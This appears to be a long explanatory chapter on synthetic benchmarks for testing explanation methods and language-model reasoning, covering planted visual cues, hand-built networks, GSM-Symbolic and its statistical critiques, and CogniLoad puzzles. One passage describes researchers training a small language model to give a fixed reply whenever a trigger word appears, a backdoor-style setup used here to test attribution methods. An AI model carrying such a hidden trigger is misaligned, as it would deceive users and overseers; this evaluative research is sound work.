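| Rotation of the animal | Yes, planted | 47% |
| Background | No | 83% |

Only about half of the participants noticed each planted cue. With 30 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the share who noticed the colour cue is roughly 27% to 61%. The cues were intentionally hard to notice, because no explanation method could have improved the result if everyone had found them just by looking at the images. The paper doesn't report how strongly the network relied on either cue, so some participants who rejected one may have been partly right.

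A follow-up tested whether explanations do any better. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, used a generator that can also measure how relevant each attribute is to the trained network. They asked 240 participants to identify the relevant attributes and compared their answers with that measurement. The study covered three kinds of help:

- The baseline simply showed various images with the network's predictions.
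- Concept-based explanations describe a network in terms of concepts, as CAVs do.
- Counterfactual explanations show how an image would have to change for the network to answer differently. An invertible neural network, whose calculations can run backwards from features to an image, produced these changed images.

People did better with the baseline, a well-arranged set of examples, than with concept-based explanations. Counterfactual explanations were about as good as the baseline overall, and helped people identify some attributes more accurately. A method therefore needs to beat this baseline before we can say that it helps. The result applies to these explanations of simple rendered animals, and a dense grid of photographs might be much harder to interpret.

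How faithfully an explanation describes the network may also be a poor guide to its usefulness. In tests with real photographs, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* found that measures of how complex an explanation looks, or how hard it is to see which feature it points to, seemed to predict failures better than measures of faithfulness.

### The rule in the data and the rule in the network

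The main objection to testing explanations with planted cues is that a simulator only records how it made the data. In Two4Two, we know that colour predicts the animal, but not whether a particular network uses colour. If an explanation gives colour no importance, the explanation could be wrong, or the network could have learned to rely on the arms. Networks can learn different rules from the same examples, as the copies of BERT did.

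*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes ground truth about the data from ground truth about the model. The first is the set of features that determine the correct label, and the second is the set of features that influence the model's prediction, including any it should not be using. An explanation method should be judged against the second.

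Elements partly addresses this objection. Nicolson and colleagues argue that a network needs to represent colour, shape and texture separately to be accurate on every combination. That rules out many shortcuts, but a network can still use a redundant cue without losing accuracy, as the red triangles show.

### Networks written by hand

One way to know what a network uses is to set its weights by hand. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) did this for small networks that each perform one simple operation, such as a weighted sum or a logical AND. They used these networks to test *feature attribution* methods, which score each input's contribution to the answer. They also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks for comparison.

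In one task, an input can cancel the effect of another. For example, a normal temperature usually suggests that a patient is at low risk, but it means little if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. A simple network with this behavior calculates $\max(0, x-10c)$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and $c$ is either 0 or 1. When $c=1$, the result is 0 and stays 0 if either input changes slightly. A method that relies on the gradient will then give both inputs a score of zero, even though $c$ cancelled the effect of $x$.

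This happened in the handwritten network, where two common gradient-based methods, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, had an average squared error of 0.175. Shapley value sampling, which measures an input's effect by adding it to different combinations of the others, had an error of 0.055. On the trained networks, the errors of the two gradient methods fell to about 0.06. Lee and colleagues suggest that these networks spread the cancellation over many units, so the gradient seldom disappears completely. The problem may therefore be smaller in practice than the results from the handwritten network imply.

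Another handwritten network revealed a programming error in the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular software library. Some of the network's inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the prediction, and a good method should ignore them. Captum's DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on this test. Lee and colleagues found that it applied a correction step at the wrong stage, and moving the step to the right place reduced the error to zero. The trained networks would not have revealed the mistake, because the faulty version's error on them was just 0.002.

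Larger models are too complicated to write by hand, so for text, Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. In a version that responded reliably to the trigger, a method that deletes words and records the effect assigned 100% of the importance to the trigger, while Integrated Gradients assigned it 4%. In a less reliable version, every method assigned the trigger less than 8%. We can't tell how much of these low scores is due to the methods and how much to the model, an uncertainty that handwritten networks avoid.

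### Pasting objects into real scenes

BIM, also known as BAM (Yang and Kim, 2019), instead compares two networks. It pastes objects from real photographs, such as dogs, into photographs of places, such as bedrooms. Each image has two labels, one for the object and one for the scene. A network can learn either label from the same images, and a faithful explanation should highlight different regions depending on which label the network learned.

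This comparison assumes only that the dog matters more to a network that names objects than to one that names scenes, so it doesn't require an exact value for how much the dog matters. But without one, it can't show whether the importance a method gives the dog is accurate for either network. Nicolson and colleagues add that BIM doesn't reveal how a network represents related concepts, since nobody knows exactly how similar the real objects and scenes are.

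Schuessler and colleagues object that the images look artificial, which removes the main advantage of using photographs in a study with people. A dog in a random bamboo forest could confuse participants, though this matters less if software compares the explanations.

### Removing a bird's wings

A more general solution is to measure what a trained network uses by changing its input. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a simulator of cartoon-like birds whose parts, such as the beak, wings and tail, determine their class. To measure how important a part $S_j$ is in image $x$, they remove it and calculate

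$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j),$$

where $f$ is the network's output for the class. Removing a part from a photograph leaves a hole that someone has to fill, but the simulator knows what is behind the wings. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the network isn't responding to something entirely new. The measurement works even if the network is inaccurate, because it describes what the network does and not what it should do.

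Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and tested six explanation methods. They measured how closely each method's distribution of importance matched that of the removal test, with 1 being an exact match. All six scored between 0.29 and 0.38, and LIME, which estimates importance by hiding segments of an image, scored lowest. But LIME scored highest on a measure of whether a method ranks important places above random ones, with 0.93 against 0.5 for guessing. It separated the bird from the background but was poor at identifying which part of the bird mattered.

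One method appears to do much better on tabular data. Each example had three numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, and the researchers set the ground truth for each number's importance by lowering it one step and measuring the change in output. The gradient method reached a similarity of 0.98, while the other five scored between 0.56 and 0.78. The gradient method's high score is mostly due to this choice of ground truth, because a gradient is the change in output per very small change in input, which is almost the same calculation. Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.64, measures how the output changes between an input of all zeros and the actual input. It may measure that change well and still score badly here.

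Removing one part at a time can also miss a cue. Suppose a network answers "wolf" if a picture contains either snow or a wolf's head. When a picture contains both, removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, so each gets an importance of zero, even though removing both would change it. Shapley values would split the credit equally between them, because whichever is added first changes the answer. Both results are correct, but under different definitions of importance.

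### Choosing what counts as the truth

These choices illustrate a broader point. In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that every ground truth in machine learning is a human construction that depends on decisions about what to measure, which categories to use and whose judgement to trust. For example, a classifier of Martian terrain was 74% accurate with 14 categories and 92% accurate with five. Which set of categories is right depends on what the classifier is for.

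Högberg and colleagues include synthetic data in this argument, although researchers sometimes call such data a "known truth". They write about data used to train and test models, but the argument also applies to tests of explanations. Whoever designs such a test decides which parts of an image count as separate features, what replaces a removed part, and whether to remove parts one at a time or together.

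That doesn't make the results arbitrary. Once a user of Elements has defined "striped triangles", an image either contains one or doesn't, and once researchers have defined importance as the effect of removing a part, they can measure it exactly. Högberg and colleagues recommend constructing several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. For explanation methods, this would mean scoring each one under more than one definition of importance. If a method does well only under the definition closest to its own calculation, as the gradient did on the tables, its score is little evidence of how well it would answer other questions about the network.

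## GSM-Symbolic, school mathematics problems turned into templates

A simulator for text can be as simple as a word problem with blanks for the names and numbers. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used such templates in *GSM-Symbolic* to test language models on school mathematics. They started from GSM8K, a fixed dataset from 2021 with 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. The problems take several steps to solve but require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

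GSM8K became a standard test, which made its scores harder to interpret. Language models learn from huge collections of text, which can include a popular test's problems and their solutions. Researchers call this *contamination*. A contaminated model can score well by recalling solutions, and nobody can tell from the score whether it did. Writing new problems in the same style helps until those leak too, but nobody can be sure that the new ones are exactly as hard as the old ones. A template is meant to avoid both leaks and differences in difficulty by producing endless new versions of a problem that need the same reasoning as the original.

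### From a problem to a template

In one GSM8K problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. The answer is $62-31-8-9=14$.

The template replaces the names and numbers with variables and keeps the relation between them. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the three kinds of toy, $a$ is the number of balls and $T$ is the total, every version must satisfy

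$$x+y+z+a=T.$$

The template also sets a range for each variable: 5 to 100 for $x$, $y$ and $z$, 85 to 200 for $a$, and 100 to 500 for $T$. In one generated version, Valeria's nephew has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings, and the total is 238, so the tube held 90 balls. Other templates have further conditions, such as that a division must give a whole number.

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote templates for 100 of the test problems and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 test sets of 100 problems. They checked ten random versions of every template by hand and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models solved. They then tested 25 models, 21 with weights that anyone can download and four from OpenAI. Each prompt began with eight examples solved step by step.

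### New names, new numbers and extra clauses

The table gives average accuracy for four of the 25 models. The last three columns refer to harder variants of the templates.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
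| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Of the 25 models, 21 did worse when the problems had new names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. Scores also varied across the 50 sets of problems, and Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart. When only the names changed, scores still varied but stayed close to the original score. Changing the numbers lowered them more, and changing both lowered them most.

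GSM-Symbolic makes problems harder by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The first added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the cost to $24. The second gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces it to $18.

For most models, accuracy fell more with the second added clause than with the first, which Mirzadeh and colleagues consider a sign that the models don't reason formally. But they note that a clause doesn't always add exactly one step. The original phone problem takes four calculations and the version with one added clause takes seven, so the number of clauses is a poor measure of difficulty. Added clauses did not lower the accuracy of o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

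The largest drops came from GSM-NoOp, a variant that adds a relevant-sounding statement as a distractor. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Another problem gives the prices of school supplies and mentions that they were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview used last year's prices. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the distractor mostly didn't help.

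Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate the steps they saw in training. The main support for this is that accuracy drops by far more than noise could explain when a problem includes a distractor, a statement irrelevant to the answer. GSM-NoOp only compares problems with and without a distractor, while CogniLoad, a generator of logic puzzles, can vary the share of distractors gradually.

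### Are the irrelevant statements irrelevant?

A forum post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), objects that many distractors are ambiguous, so a sensible solver might use them. Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's team worked, never released GSM-NoOp, so for the post Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distractors for GSM-Symbolic problems. GPT-5.5 then judged which were truly irrelevant and kept 117 of 945. For example, it rejected a remark that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which could well change his score.

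For GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the unfiltered distractors produced almost the same drop in accuracy as in the original paper. With the filtered distractors, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, and no model's drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The result shows that the wording of the distractor matters a lot, but the filter itself may have removed the effect. GPT-5.5 is also a language model, so it may label a statement ambiguous for the same reason that other models act on it. The 117 remaining problems would then be the ones that don't mislead language models. ImageNet-D has the opposite bias, since it keeps only pictures that models got wrong. A second model used as judge kept 36% of the distractors instead of 12%, and the two judges often disagreed, but the drop disappeared with either one. Having people judge the distractors would be a better test.

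Ambiguity does not excuse every mistake. Small kiwis still count toward the total, and someone buying erasers today pays today's price. The original examples do show errors, but nobody can tell how many of the other questions were fair without the dataset.

### How large a drop could be noise?

The smaller drops, from new names and numbers, raise a statistical problem. A model that solves 90 of the 100 original problems has an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of

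$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{100}}=0.03,$$

or 3 percentage points. The 95% range is roughly 84% to 96%. If the same model gets 86% on the generated problems, it may simply have been lucky on the originals.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to test whether the average of the 50 new scores differs from a fixed value, here the score on the original problems. For Phi-3.5-mini, the 50 scores have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the standard error of their average is $3.4/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.5 points. The original score of 88% is 5.9 points, or about 12 standard errors, above this average, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a difference.

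But the test treats 88% as exact, when it is an estimate from 100 answers with a standard error of 3.2 points. Generating more versions makes the average of the new scores more precise, but not the original score. With both errors included, the same gap is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of about 2. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) makes this objection and proposes a two-sample z-test, which accounts for the uncertainty in both scores.

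They also argue that the variation between the 50 sets is unsurprising. If Phi-3.5-mini had an 82.1% chance of solving each problem, chance alone would give its scores a standard deviation of 3.8 points, slightly more than the observed 3.4. The observed figure is probably smaller because every set uses the same 100 templates and so has the same mixture of easy and hard problems.

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not statistically significant under these assumptions, and that they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly. But they reject the idea that a model which understands a problem solves it with some probability. They argue that a true reasoner would get the same result, right or wrong, on every renamed version of a problem. They show that Gemma2-9b's results vary even when only the names change.

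The point about consistency is fair, because changing a name in a problem should not affect whether a model solves it. But it doesn't support the claim that accuracy fell, since a model can be inconsistent and still have the same average on old and new problems. A reasoner who sometimes miscalculates would also be inconsistent. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that people seldom make such mistakes on simple problems when they can write down their working.

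### Comparing each problem with its own versions

The two-sample test has a weakness too. It ignores the fact that each generated problem has an original with the same structure, so it can miss a real drop. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, instead used a mixed model, which gives each template its own level of difficulty. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, the model is

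$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1 v+u_t,$$

where $v$ is 1 for a generated problem and 0 for an original, and $u_t$ is the effect of template $t$. The quantity $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of a correct answer. The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures how much the odds change when a generated version replaces the original. To find out how certain this estimate was, the researchers repeated the calculation 2,000 times on random selections of templates.

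They reran the test on 20 of the models with downloadable weights. Eight showed a significant change in accuracy, always a drop. Only phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant after the Holm–Bonferroni correction for testing 20 models.

The other models may also have been affected. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the generated problems, and the average drop was 5.3 points. With only 100 original problems, a drop of that size is hard to confirm for any single model. The 19 drops also aren't independent evidence, because all the models answered the same problems. If the generated versions were harder, all the models would tend to score lower.

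The rerun also casts doubt on some of the original figures. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that Gemma-7b's score dropped from 50.0% to 25.6%, but Długosz and colleagues found almost no drop (48.0% to 47.7%). In the original results, each of five basic models has the same score on the generated problems as its version with further training to follow instructions. The instruction-trained Gemma-7b scored 22.8% in the rerun, so 25.6% may be that version's score, listed for both by mistake. Differences in prompts or model versions could also account for some of the disagreement.

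### The new numbers were larger

A template for testing contamination should change the names and values of a problem but not its difficulty. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty the same by choosing ranges close to the original values. They had to widen some ranges to get enough valid versions, but reported that the range of numbers had not increased significantly.

Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the original and generated problems, and found that the numbers in the generated problems were larger. The biggest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) was 0.12, which means that the share of numbers at or below some value was 12 percentage points higher in the original problems. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

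The toy problem shows how this can happen. Ivanova and colleagues point out that its template cannot produce the original problem, because the original total of 62 and answer of 14 lie outside the template's ranges. To see whether this might matter, they had Phi-3.5-mini solve simple additions and used the results to estimate its chance of getting all three calculations in the toy problem right. The estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones that include the original values. For Llama3-8B, the difference was less than a percentage point. These estimates concern one template, and the model may calculate more reliably when it writes out its steps.

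Mirzadeh and colleagues have some evidence that arithmetic errors explain only part of the drop in accuracy on the generated problems. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the generated problems. If a solution has four equations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but they reported a drop of 7.9 points for this model.

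Długosz and colleagues measured the effect of number size on whole problems by adding the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each one, so making a number ten times larger adds 1 to the total. This total, or load, is about 5.1 for the original toy problem, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, and 7.4 for Valeria's version, with 71, 47, 30 and 238. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of load multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.74, so the larger numbers in Valeria's version would roughly halve the odds.

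The table shows the eight models with significant drops. An odds ratio of 0.5 means the odds of a correct answer were half as high on a generated problem as on its original.

| Model | Originals | Generated | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
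| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

The last column doesn't correct for testing several models. Number size accounts for much of the drop in Phi-3.5-mini. It accounts for little of the drop in gemma-2b, whose odds ratio hardly changed, although the result was no longer significant. It accounts for essentially none of the drop in gemma-2-9b, Mathstral and Llama-3-8B.

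GSM-Symbolic changed both whether a model could have seen a problem before and how large its numbers were, so either change could explain a drop in accuracy. Templates make this easy to fix, because the experimenter can match the number ranges to those of the original problems, or vary number size separately and measure its effect.

Whether the distinction matters depends on what counts as reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues and Długosz and colleagues both exclude arithmetic, but arithmetic and reasoning errors can be hard to separate in a wrong answer. Given Valeria's problem, Mistral-7B-Instruct added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total from this sum instead of the reverse, got −80, and concluded that the problem contained an error. The first mistake is arithmetic, but the second would have made the answer wrong even if the sum had been correct.

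### Different models, different failures

To find out what caused the drops, Długosz and colleagues gave the eight models four new prompts. Two reworded the solved examples, and one of these also listed the given quantities and the quantity to find. The other two asked for a short Python program, so that the computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant with any of the new prompts.

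The evidence is clearest for phi-2. It did much worse on the generated problems than on the originals when it answered in words, but with the simpler programming prompt it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the generated versions, and the size of the numbers no longer affected its accuracy. Phi-2 could evidently set up most of these calculations but often failed to carry them out.

Gemma-2b's drop in accuracy from the original problems to the generated ones disappeared when the prompt listed the quantities. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble remembering which number belongs to which object. The scores support this only weakly, because most of the gap closed through lower accuracy on the original problems. Compared with the other reworded prompt, the one listing the quantities raised accuracy on the generated problems from 10.9% to 14.5% but lowered it on the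 originals from 21% to 12%.

Llama-3-8B performed poorly with the new formats themselves. Its accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% with one reworded prompt and to 16% with the other, and it often gave no answer. The researchers compare this to a person trying to do two tasks at once. Only gemma-2-9b and Mathstral fit the original explanation well, since their drops were significant only with the standard prompt and didn't depend on number size. They may have relied on patterns learned from GSM8K or similar text.

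These are hypotheses based on the models' answers, as Długosz and colleagues acknowledge, and testing them would require examining what happens inside the models. All 20 models are also small and several years old, so their failures are weak evidence about the best current systems.

### The same problem in 15 languages

Templates can also help separate a model's command of a language from its ability to solve the problem. Tests in different languages usually contain different problems, so a lower score in one may only mean that its problems are harder. For *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026), native speakers translated the 100 templates with help from language models, so that each problem has the same calculations in all 15 languages. The dataset has 20 versions of every template in each language, for a total of 30,000 problems.

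The translators adapted names, currencies and units, because an Icelandic problem about miles and dollars would be unrealistic. This could make number size a confound again, since prices in yen usually have more digits than prices in dollars. The researchers also reviewed the templates that Claude Opus 4.8 got wrong, to find faulty ones. One problem asked how much more likely a die is to show a number above 3 than to show two even numbers in a row. The probabilities are 50% and 25%, so the answer could be a ratio or a difference of 25 percentage points, and the researchers reworded the question to ask for the difference. An automatic check now confirms that the original values satisfy each template's conditions, and it would have caught the fault in the toy problem.

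Models did worse in languages with less text on the web and in languages whose grammar differs more from English. The researchers estimate that a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. Larger models and models that reason before answering had smaller performance gaps between languages with a lot of web text and languages with little, but neither size nor reasoning clearly reduced the gaps associated with grammar.

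Because each template includes a worked solution, Enevoldsen and colleagues could check whether a model had picked out the right numbers, reached the right intermediate results and given the right answer. The effect of having little text in a language grew from one stage to the next, so the difficulty wasn't only in understanding the question. Part of the increase at the last stage may come from formatting, because models were told to put their answer in a box, and an answer the program couldn't find counted as wrong. They followed this instruction 94.5% of the time in German but only 77.1% in Marathi.

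The generated problems were harder than the originals here too, by 3.1 points on average across languages. The difference was 5.5 points in Russian and 1.7 points in English, where it may be zero (95% range −0.6 to 4.0). The amount of web text in a language did not predict the size of this difference, although it was a good predictor of models' overall performance in that language.

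## CogniLoad, logic puzzles with settings for length, difficulty and distractors

GSM-Symbolic's problems are only a few sentences long, even with an irrelevant statement added. A simulator can generate much longer texts and control how much of each text matters to the answer. An early example is bAbI, which Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. It simulates a small world in which people move between places, pick up objects and drop them. The program describes each action in a short sentence and works out the answers to questions from the state of the world.

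In one story, John is in the playground, John picks up the football and Bob goes to the kitchen. Answering "Where is the football?" requires the first two sentences, and the third is a distractor. Weston and colleagues designed 20 kinds of task, each meant to test a single skill, so that a failure would show what a model lacked. But some tasks also differed in length. According to *What's my model inside of?* (2024), the stories averaged 6 sentences when the question required one fact, 15.5 when it required two and 51.9 when it required three. A model that fails on three facts may have trouble combining them, remembering a long story or ignoring the other 49 or so sentences.

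Collections of existing long documents, such as LongBench, which covers many tasks in two languages, have the same problem. A question about a longer document may also need more reasoning, come with more irrelevant text and concern a different subject. In *CogniLoad*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025) built a puzzle generator to separate these factors. The name comes from cognitive load theory in psychology, which distinguishes the difficulty of a task from the extra effort caused by how it is presented.

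### A puzzle with three people

A CogniLoad puzzle describes several people, lists in order the statements that change them, and ends with a question about one person. The user sets the difficulty $d$, the number of statements $N$ and the percentage $\rho$ of relevant statements, which apply to the person in the question. The rest are distractors, which apply only to other people.

The invented puzzle below follows the rules for $d=3$, with $N=4$ and $\rho=50\%$. (The puzzles in the experiments had at least 20 statements.) At the start:

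- Anna wears green socks and white gloves and last listened to disco.
- Carl wears purple socks and white gloves and last listened to disco.
- Ruth wears green socks and black gloves and last listened to jazz.

The question is what colour of gloves Anna is wearing at the end.

| Statement | Applies to | Anna afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The people wearing green socks listen to rock. | Anna and Ruth | Green socks, white gloves, rock |
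| 2. The people who last listened to disco put on black gloves. | Carl | No change |
| 3. The people wearing white gloves who last listened to rock put on red socks and yellow gloves. | Anna | Red socks, yellow gloves, rock |
| 4. The people wearing green socks put on purple gloves. | Ruth | No change |

The answer is yellow. The order matters because statement 2 would have applied to Anna if statement 1 had not changed her music first. A solver who forgot that her socks had changed would wrongly apply statement 4 and answer purple.

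Every statement has the same logical form. If $S_t(p,c)$ is the value of attribute $c$ for person $p$ after statement $t$, then for every person $p$,

$$\bigwedge_{c\in C_t}\big[S_{t-1}(p,c)=v_{c,t}\big]\;\Rightarrow\;\bigwedge_{c\in U_t}\big[S_t(p,c)=u_{c,t}\big].$$

Here $C_t$ contains the attributes that the statement checks, and $U_t$ contains the attributes it changes. Anyone who has all the values $v$ gets the new values $u$. Other attributes stay the same, which the model must assume because the prompt doesn't state it.

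To write a distractor, the program picks someone other than the person in the question and copies between one and $d$ conditions from the chosen person's current state. It accepts the statement only if the person in the question fails at least one condition. It also rejects a distractor that would make anyone else identical to the person in the question, since no later statement could then apply to one of them without the other.

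Another rule may leak the answer. A distractor can't give anyone the value that the person in the question currently has. Once Anna's gloves are yellow, for example, no distractor can put yellow gloves on Carl or Ruth. At $d=1$ there are only three possible values, so if a puzzle ends with many distractors, the value missing from them is probably the answer. The published results don't show whether any model uses this shortcut. Testing a simple program that guesses this way would show how much the leak helps, as the blind model did for CLEVR.

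### Scores for 22 models

Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 models that reason at length before answering. They used all 140 combinations of five levels of difficulty, four lengths and seven proportions of distractors. Thirteen models with downloadable weights attempted 100 puzzles per combination, and the other nine, including all the commercial ones, attempted 10. The table shows how accuracy changed with the number of statements for five of the models, averaged over the other two settings.

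| Model | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 76% |
| o3 | 99% | 98% | 94% | 68% |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 99% | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89% | 66% | 48% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 55% | 38% | 26% |

Length had the largest effect of the three settings. At 250 statements, only gpt-5 and o3 solved more than half of the puzzles, and most of the other models scored 20–30%.

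These low scores are close to guessing. The number of possible values rises with $d$, so a random guess is right a third of the time at $d=1$ and about a tenth of the time at $d=10$, with an average of roughly 19% across the five difficulty levels. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 33%, 28%, 19%, 14% and 11% at these levels. Guessing would score about 33%, 25%, 17%, 13% and 9%, so the model's decline is almost no evidence of how it copes with difficulty.

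Guessing matters much less for stronger models. From $d=1$ to $d=10$, gpt-5 fell from 100% to 82% and o3 from 96% to 80%. Twelve of the 22 models were below 50% by $d=5$. The decline wasn't always steady. QwQ-32B, for example, rose from 62% at $d=1$ to 69% at $d=3$ before falling.

Many models had a U-shaped response to distractors, doing worst when 25–50% of the statements were relevant and better when fewer or more were. The dip was deeper in harder puzzles and mostly disappeared in the longest ones. Exceptions included EXAONE-Deep-32B, which scored 47% when 5% of the statements were relevant and 32% when 95% were.

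### From a regression to a 50% threshold

To summarise each model's results, Kaiser and colleagues fitted a regression for the probability $p$ of a correct answer:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+b_1 d+b_2\log_{10}N+b_3\rho+b_4\rho^2.$$

They estimated the coefficients $b_0$ to $b_4$ separately for each model. The squared term allows for the U-shape. $\rho$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The left side is zero when $p$ is 50%, so setting two factors to their averages and solving for the third gives the model's 50% threshold for that factor.

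For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (Llama-70B from here on), the coefficients are 8.36, −0.30, −3.28, −3.50 and 3.92. The average difficulty is 5.2 and the average $\rho$ is 0.5, so the terms without $N$ add up to

$$8.36-0.30(5.2)-3.50(0.5)+3.92(0.5)^2=6.03.$$

The length threshold is therefore $N=10^{6.03/3.28}$, or about 69 statements. The published figure is 69.8, and the difference comes from rounding the coefficients. The same method gives a difficulty threshold of about 5.

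The thresholds for the strongest models are extrapolations. The length thresholds are 383 statements for gpt-5 and 357 for o3, but the longest puzzles had 250. The difficulty thresholds, 14.8 and 19.1, are higher than the generator can produce, because $d$ is also the number of attributes and the program has only 12 kinds of attribute.

The threshold for the percentage of relevant statements has a more serious problem, because a U-shaped accuracy curve can cross 50% twice. Kaiser and colleagues define the threshold as the smallest share of relevant statements a model needs to stay at 50% accuracy, and interpret a low value as resistance to distractors. Llama-70B's published threshold is 53%, but its regression coefficients imply another crossing at about 36%, and predicted accuracy is below 50% only between the two. The model scored 61% when just 5% of statements were relevant, so it evidently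 doesn't need 53% to reach 50% accuracy.

For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the published threshold of 16% is the lower crossing. The regression predicts that this model scores above half when less than 16% of the statements are relevant and below half when more are. The low threshold therefore shows only that the model does better when few statements are relevant, not that it strongly resists distractors.

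The regression also assumes that each setting changes the log odds by the same amount whatever the others are. In a poster for the ICLR 2026 conference, Kaiser and colleagues report that this assumption fails for most models. In 17 of the 22, length and difficulty together hurt performance more than the sum of their separate effects, although gpt-5 and o3 showed no detectable interactions. A single threshold for length therefore doesn't show that most models can handle more statements in easy puzzles than in difficult ones.

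### Fewer distractors, more relevant statements

Kaiser and colleagues present the three settings as independent. The user can choose any combination, but changing one setting can change several properties of the puzzle. At $N=100$, raising the percentage of relevant statements from 5% to 50% replaces 45 distractors with relevant statements. Accuracy may rise because there is less to ignore, or fall because there are more changes to follow. They acknowledge in the poster that these two effects compete, which could produce the U-shape.

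The distractors also take work. A reader can skip the remark about small kiwis in GSM-Symbolic, but even a solver who follows only Anna has to check whether each CogniLoad statement applies to her. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) measure this work as

$$W=\sum_{t=1}^{N}k_t+\sum_{t\in\text{relevant}}m_t,$$

where $k_t$ is the number of conditions in statement $t$ and $m_t$ the number of changes it makes. Anna's puzzle has five conditions and three changes in the relevant statements, so $W=8$. At $d=5$ and $N=100$, statements have about three conditions and three changes on average. Raising the percentage from 5% to 50% therefore increases the work from about 315 to 450 operations.

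Setting the number of relevant statements and the number of distractors directly solves this problem. The total length still changes with either number, but one can stay fixed while the other varies. The existing puzzles include suitable combinations, shown below with the accuracy that the published regressions predict at average difficulty.

| Puzzle | Relevant statements | Distractors | gpt-5, predicted | Llama-70B, predicted |
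|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N=50$, $\rho=50\%$ | 25 | 25 | 99% | 61% |
| $N=100$, $\rho=25\%$ | 25 | 75 | 98% | 40% |
| $N=250$, $\rho=10\%$ | 25 | 225 | 92% | 20% |
| $N=100$, $\rho=75\%$ | 75 | 25 | 95% | 46% |
| $N=250$, $\rho=90\%$ | 225 | 25 | 78% | 26% |

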